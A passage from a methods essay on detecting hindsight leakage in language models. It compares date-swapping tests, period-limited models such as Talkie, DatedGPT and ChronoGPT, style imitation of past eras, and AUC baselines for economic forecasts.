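A model can also fail for innocent reasons. It may mistake the forecast date for the limit, or it may react to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev give the deliberately far-fetched example of years that are common in science fiction, but such reactions are more plausible given the earlier finding that irrelevant dates in a system prompt can shift benchmark scores. The model may also fail to apply the date consistently. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can state the year it was given while using verb tenses that imply another.

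The researchers measured the models' reaction to dates separately by setting the limit at August 2025, close to the models' release, and comparing forecast dates up to 2035. The models had no later knowledge to leak, so any difference came from the date. This comparison serves the same purpose as a control rewording. The differences were usually much smaller than those between real and fake dates, but Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month, so a tester should change the year and keep the month. Qwen3 failed Test I even with the months matched.

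A tester could adapt Test I to the pension item by supplying the same interest rates, company accounts and price history in two prompts, one dated November 2021 and the other November 2031. If the prompts say "Web3", the comparison is unfair, because an industry that has survived another ten years may really be a safer investment. The generic term "online services" has less of this problem, so the fake date test works better on the stripped version.

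### Models that stop at a chosen date

Period-limited models don't need instructions because the later events aren't in their training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its makers also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained it on recent web pages.

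The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, but removing questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Comparing the two models on unfiltered questions would therefore overstate how much less capable the older model is. They were similar on core language and arithmetic tasks.

Levine and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes partly from poor scans. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Old books and patents also cover different subjects from the web. Poor scans or the different mix of subjects, rather than knowledge of the years after 1930, could therefore explain a difference between the twins' conclusions.

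The cutoff isn't perfect either. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The current one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, probably because modern introductions or misdated documents got past the filter. Its makers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it to converse, but they then used Claude models to judge its answers and supply practice conversations, which brought in some modern habits. A tester should ask a period-limited model directly about the later events before assuming it has no information about them.

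#### Why these models need neutral replacements

Talkie has a 1930 cutoff, so asking it about "Web3" by name doesn't work. It may make up a meaning instead of indicating that the word is unfamiliar. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from a family of twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Claude Code came out in February 2025, but when asked "What is Claude Code?", the 2024 model confidently described something that doesn't exist.

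The tester has to use a neutral replacement for a term like "Web3", and for Talkie even "online services" is too modern. "A company whose customers hold shares they can sell to one another" might work, though it leaves out most of the subject. The modern model must receive the same wording. If only the modern model saw "Web3", a difference between the answers could come from the label or from the model's later knowledge. The wording should also suit both models, since rewriting the HellaSwag scenes in an older style lowered the scores of modern models and raised those of two period-limited ones.

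Two models from the DatedGPT family are more closely matched than Talkie and a commercial model. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, filtered by the date when a web crawler collected the page. A tester could give the stripped pension item to the models with cutoffs in 2020 and 2024. Only the 2024 model's training text could include accounts of the crash. Giving that model the item again with "Web3" restored would then measure the effect of the label.

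Yan and colleagues used the family in a similar way on 61,290 news headlines about companies. They had two models classify each headline as good or bad for the share price: one with a cutoff before the year of the headline, and the 2024 model, whose training data could include what happened next. The extra information in the 2024 model's judgments predicted the next day's return, by 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. That information probably came from hindsight, but the 2024 model also scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on ordinary benchmarks (an average of 41.8 against 39.4), so some of the difference may be due to general ability.

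Each of these models took about 2,000 hours of computing on a high-end A100 chip, which a university can afford, but they are far too small to rank five causes sensibly. A tester can use them to learn whether later text changes an answer, but a large commercial model may respond differently.

#### Imitating the period

Showing a modern model some old prose and asking it to write from that time would be much cheaper, but this worked poorly with GPT-4o. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave the model passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, along with the year, and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to date text, placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help.

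Further training worked better. After the researchers trained the smaller GPT-4o-mini on period passages, the dating model could hardly distinguish the retrained model's output from real text of the time, but people could. Experts asked to pick the genuine passage from four chose it 56% of the time and the retrained model's passage 30% of the time. The researchers also built a small model, GPT-1914, from books of 1880 to 1914, at an estimated cost of $1,440. It matched the style well but wrote less coherently.

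The newest models are much better at style. In *Chronologic*, from the same group, GPT-4o's answers sounded 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's were off by only four years. But a separate classifier still easily told Astra's answers from authentic ones, and the researchers describe characters who say "thee" and "thou" too often and women who are too pious.

Talkie shows the opposite pattern. When the test was which of several answers a model rated most probable, Talkie picked the authentic period passage more often than its web-trained twin (25% against 14% on the open-ended writing questions). When the models had to write their own answers, Talkie's conversational version scored 33 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 scored 72. A modern model can therefore write a convincing answer for 1884 because it was trained on a lot of text about 1884 and what came after, so a convincing answer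 is not evidence that the later material had no influence.

### Why chance is the wrong baseline

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) show in *Reading or Remembering?* that a modern model given only dates can guess outcomes better than a coin toss without knowing any of them, so its guesses can look like memory when they aren't.

They asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above or below an annual rate of 2%, for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The prompt contained the quarter and no economic data. They scored the answers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen weak one, with ties counting as half:

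$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{strong}} > s_{\text{weak}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{strong}} = s_{\text{weak}}).$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores average 0.5. But a model that hasn't seen the outcomes doesn't have to answer at random. Take an invented example with two decades of ten quarters each. The first decade has 8 strong quarters and 2 weak ones, and the second has 4 strong and 6 weak. A model that knows nothing about individual quarters but gives every quarter in the first decade the same higher score gets

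$$\text{AUC} = \frac{8 \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(8 \times 2 + 4 \times 6)}{12 \times 8} = \frac{68}{96} \approx 0.71.$$

It might favour the first decade because of a vague association between round years and prosperity. The score would be the same.

The researchers therefore compared modern models with ChronoGPT, a family of period-limited models with yearly cutoffs:

| Model | Could it have read the outcomes? | AUC |
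|---|---|---|
| Rule based on growth before the year began | No | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, using the latest version from before each document | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | About half of them | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | Nearly all | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nearly all | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nearly all | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | Nearly all | 0.83 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that associations with dates and eras can produce an AUC of up to about 0.64. The model that reached this figure could have read some of the answers, but it still scored about 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, whose answers it could not have known. Another version scored 0.70 on the 21 quarters after its 2019 cutoff, but this estimate is very uncertain because it covers so few quarters. If a modern model scored 0.62, it would be doing better than chance, but the score would not be evidence of memory.

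Six of the seven modern models beat the result in the second row of the table by a statistically significant margin, even after correction for the number of comparisons. None significantly beat the ChronoGPT model with the 2024 cutoff after the same correction, and the one modern model of similar size was only 0.02 ahead of it. The larger models may remember more because they have more parameters and training text, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap.

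A model can also remember an outcome without using it. The researchers used models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to forecast economic growth. When the readings came from models with later knowledge, forecast errors ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with the period-limited readings. With only 50 quarters to compare, the test could reliably detect only improvements of at least roughly 9 to 13%, so it could have missed a benefit of a few percent from hindsight.

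If a modern model accurately guesses which proposals later succeeded, even with their era-bound terms replaced, the tester should give the same reworded proposals to a model whose training data ends before the outcomes were decided. The earlier model's accuracy serves as a baseline, and only the difference between the two should count as possible memory.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it holds fixed | Cost | Main confound |
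|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing terms | The model, the date and, if the replacement is good, the relevant facts | Few runs, but people must check every pair | Information lost with the label |
| Changing the date | The model, the question and the statistics | Many runs per item, plus a check on dates alone | The model's reaction to the date itself |
| Asking about events after the cutoff | The model and the type of question | Few usable questions, or a long wait | Differences in difficulty and background knowledge |
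| Using a period-limited model | The prompt | Thousands of chip hours for a new model, or reliance on a small existing one | Model size and training data |

For the pension item, changing the date is the best place to start because it uses the same model and needs no new events. If the model rejects the investment when it is dated 2021 but accepts it on identical figures for later dates such as 2031 and 2035, knowledge of the 2020s is probably affecting the decision. To check whether the crash itself is responsible, the tester could then compare the 2020 and 2024 DatedGPT models. Asking the commercial model about a Web3 investment made after its cutoff would give cleaner evidence, but the tester would have to wait a year to learn the outcome.
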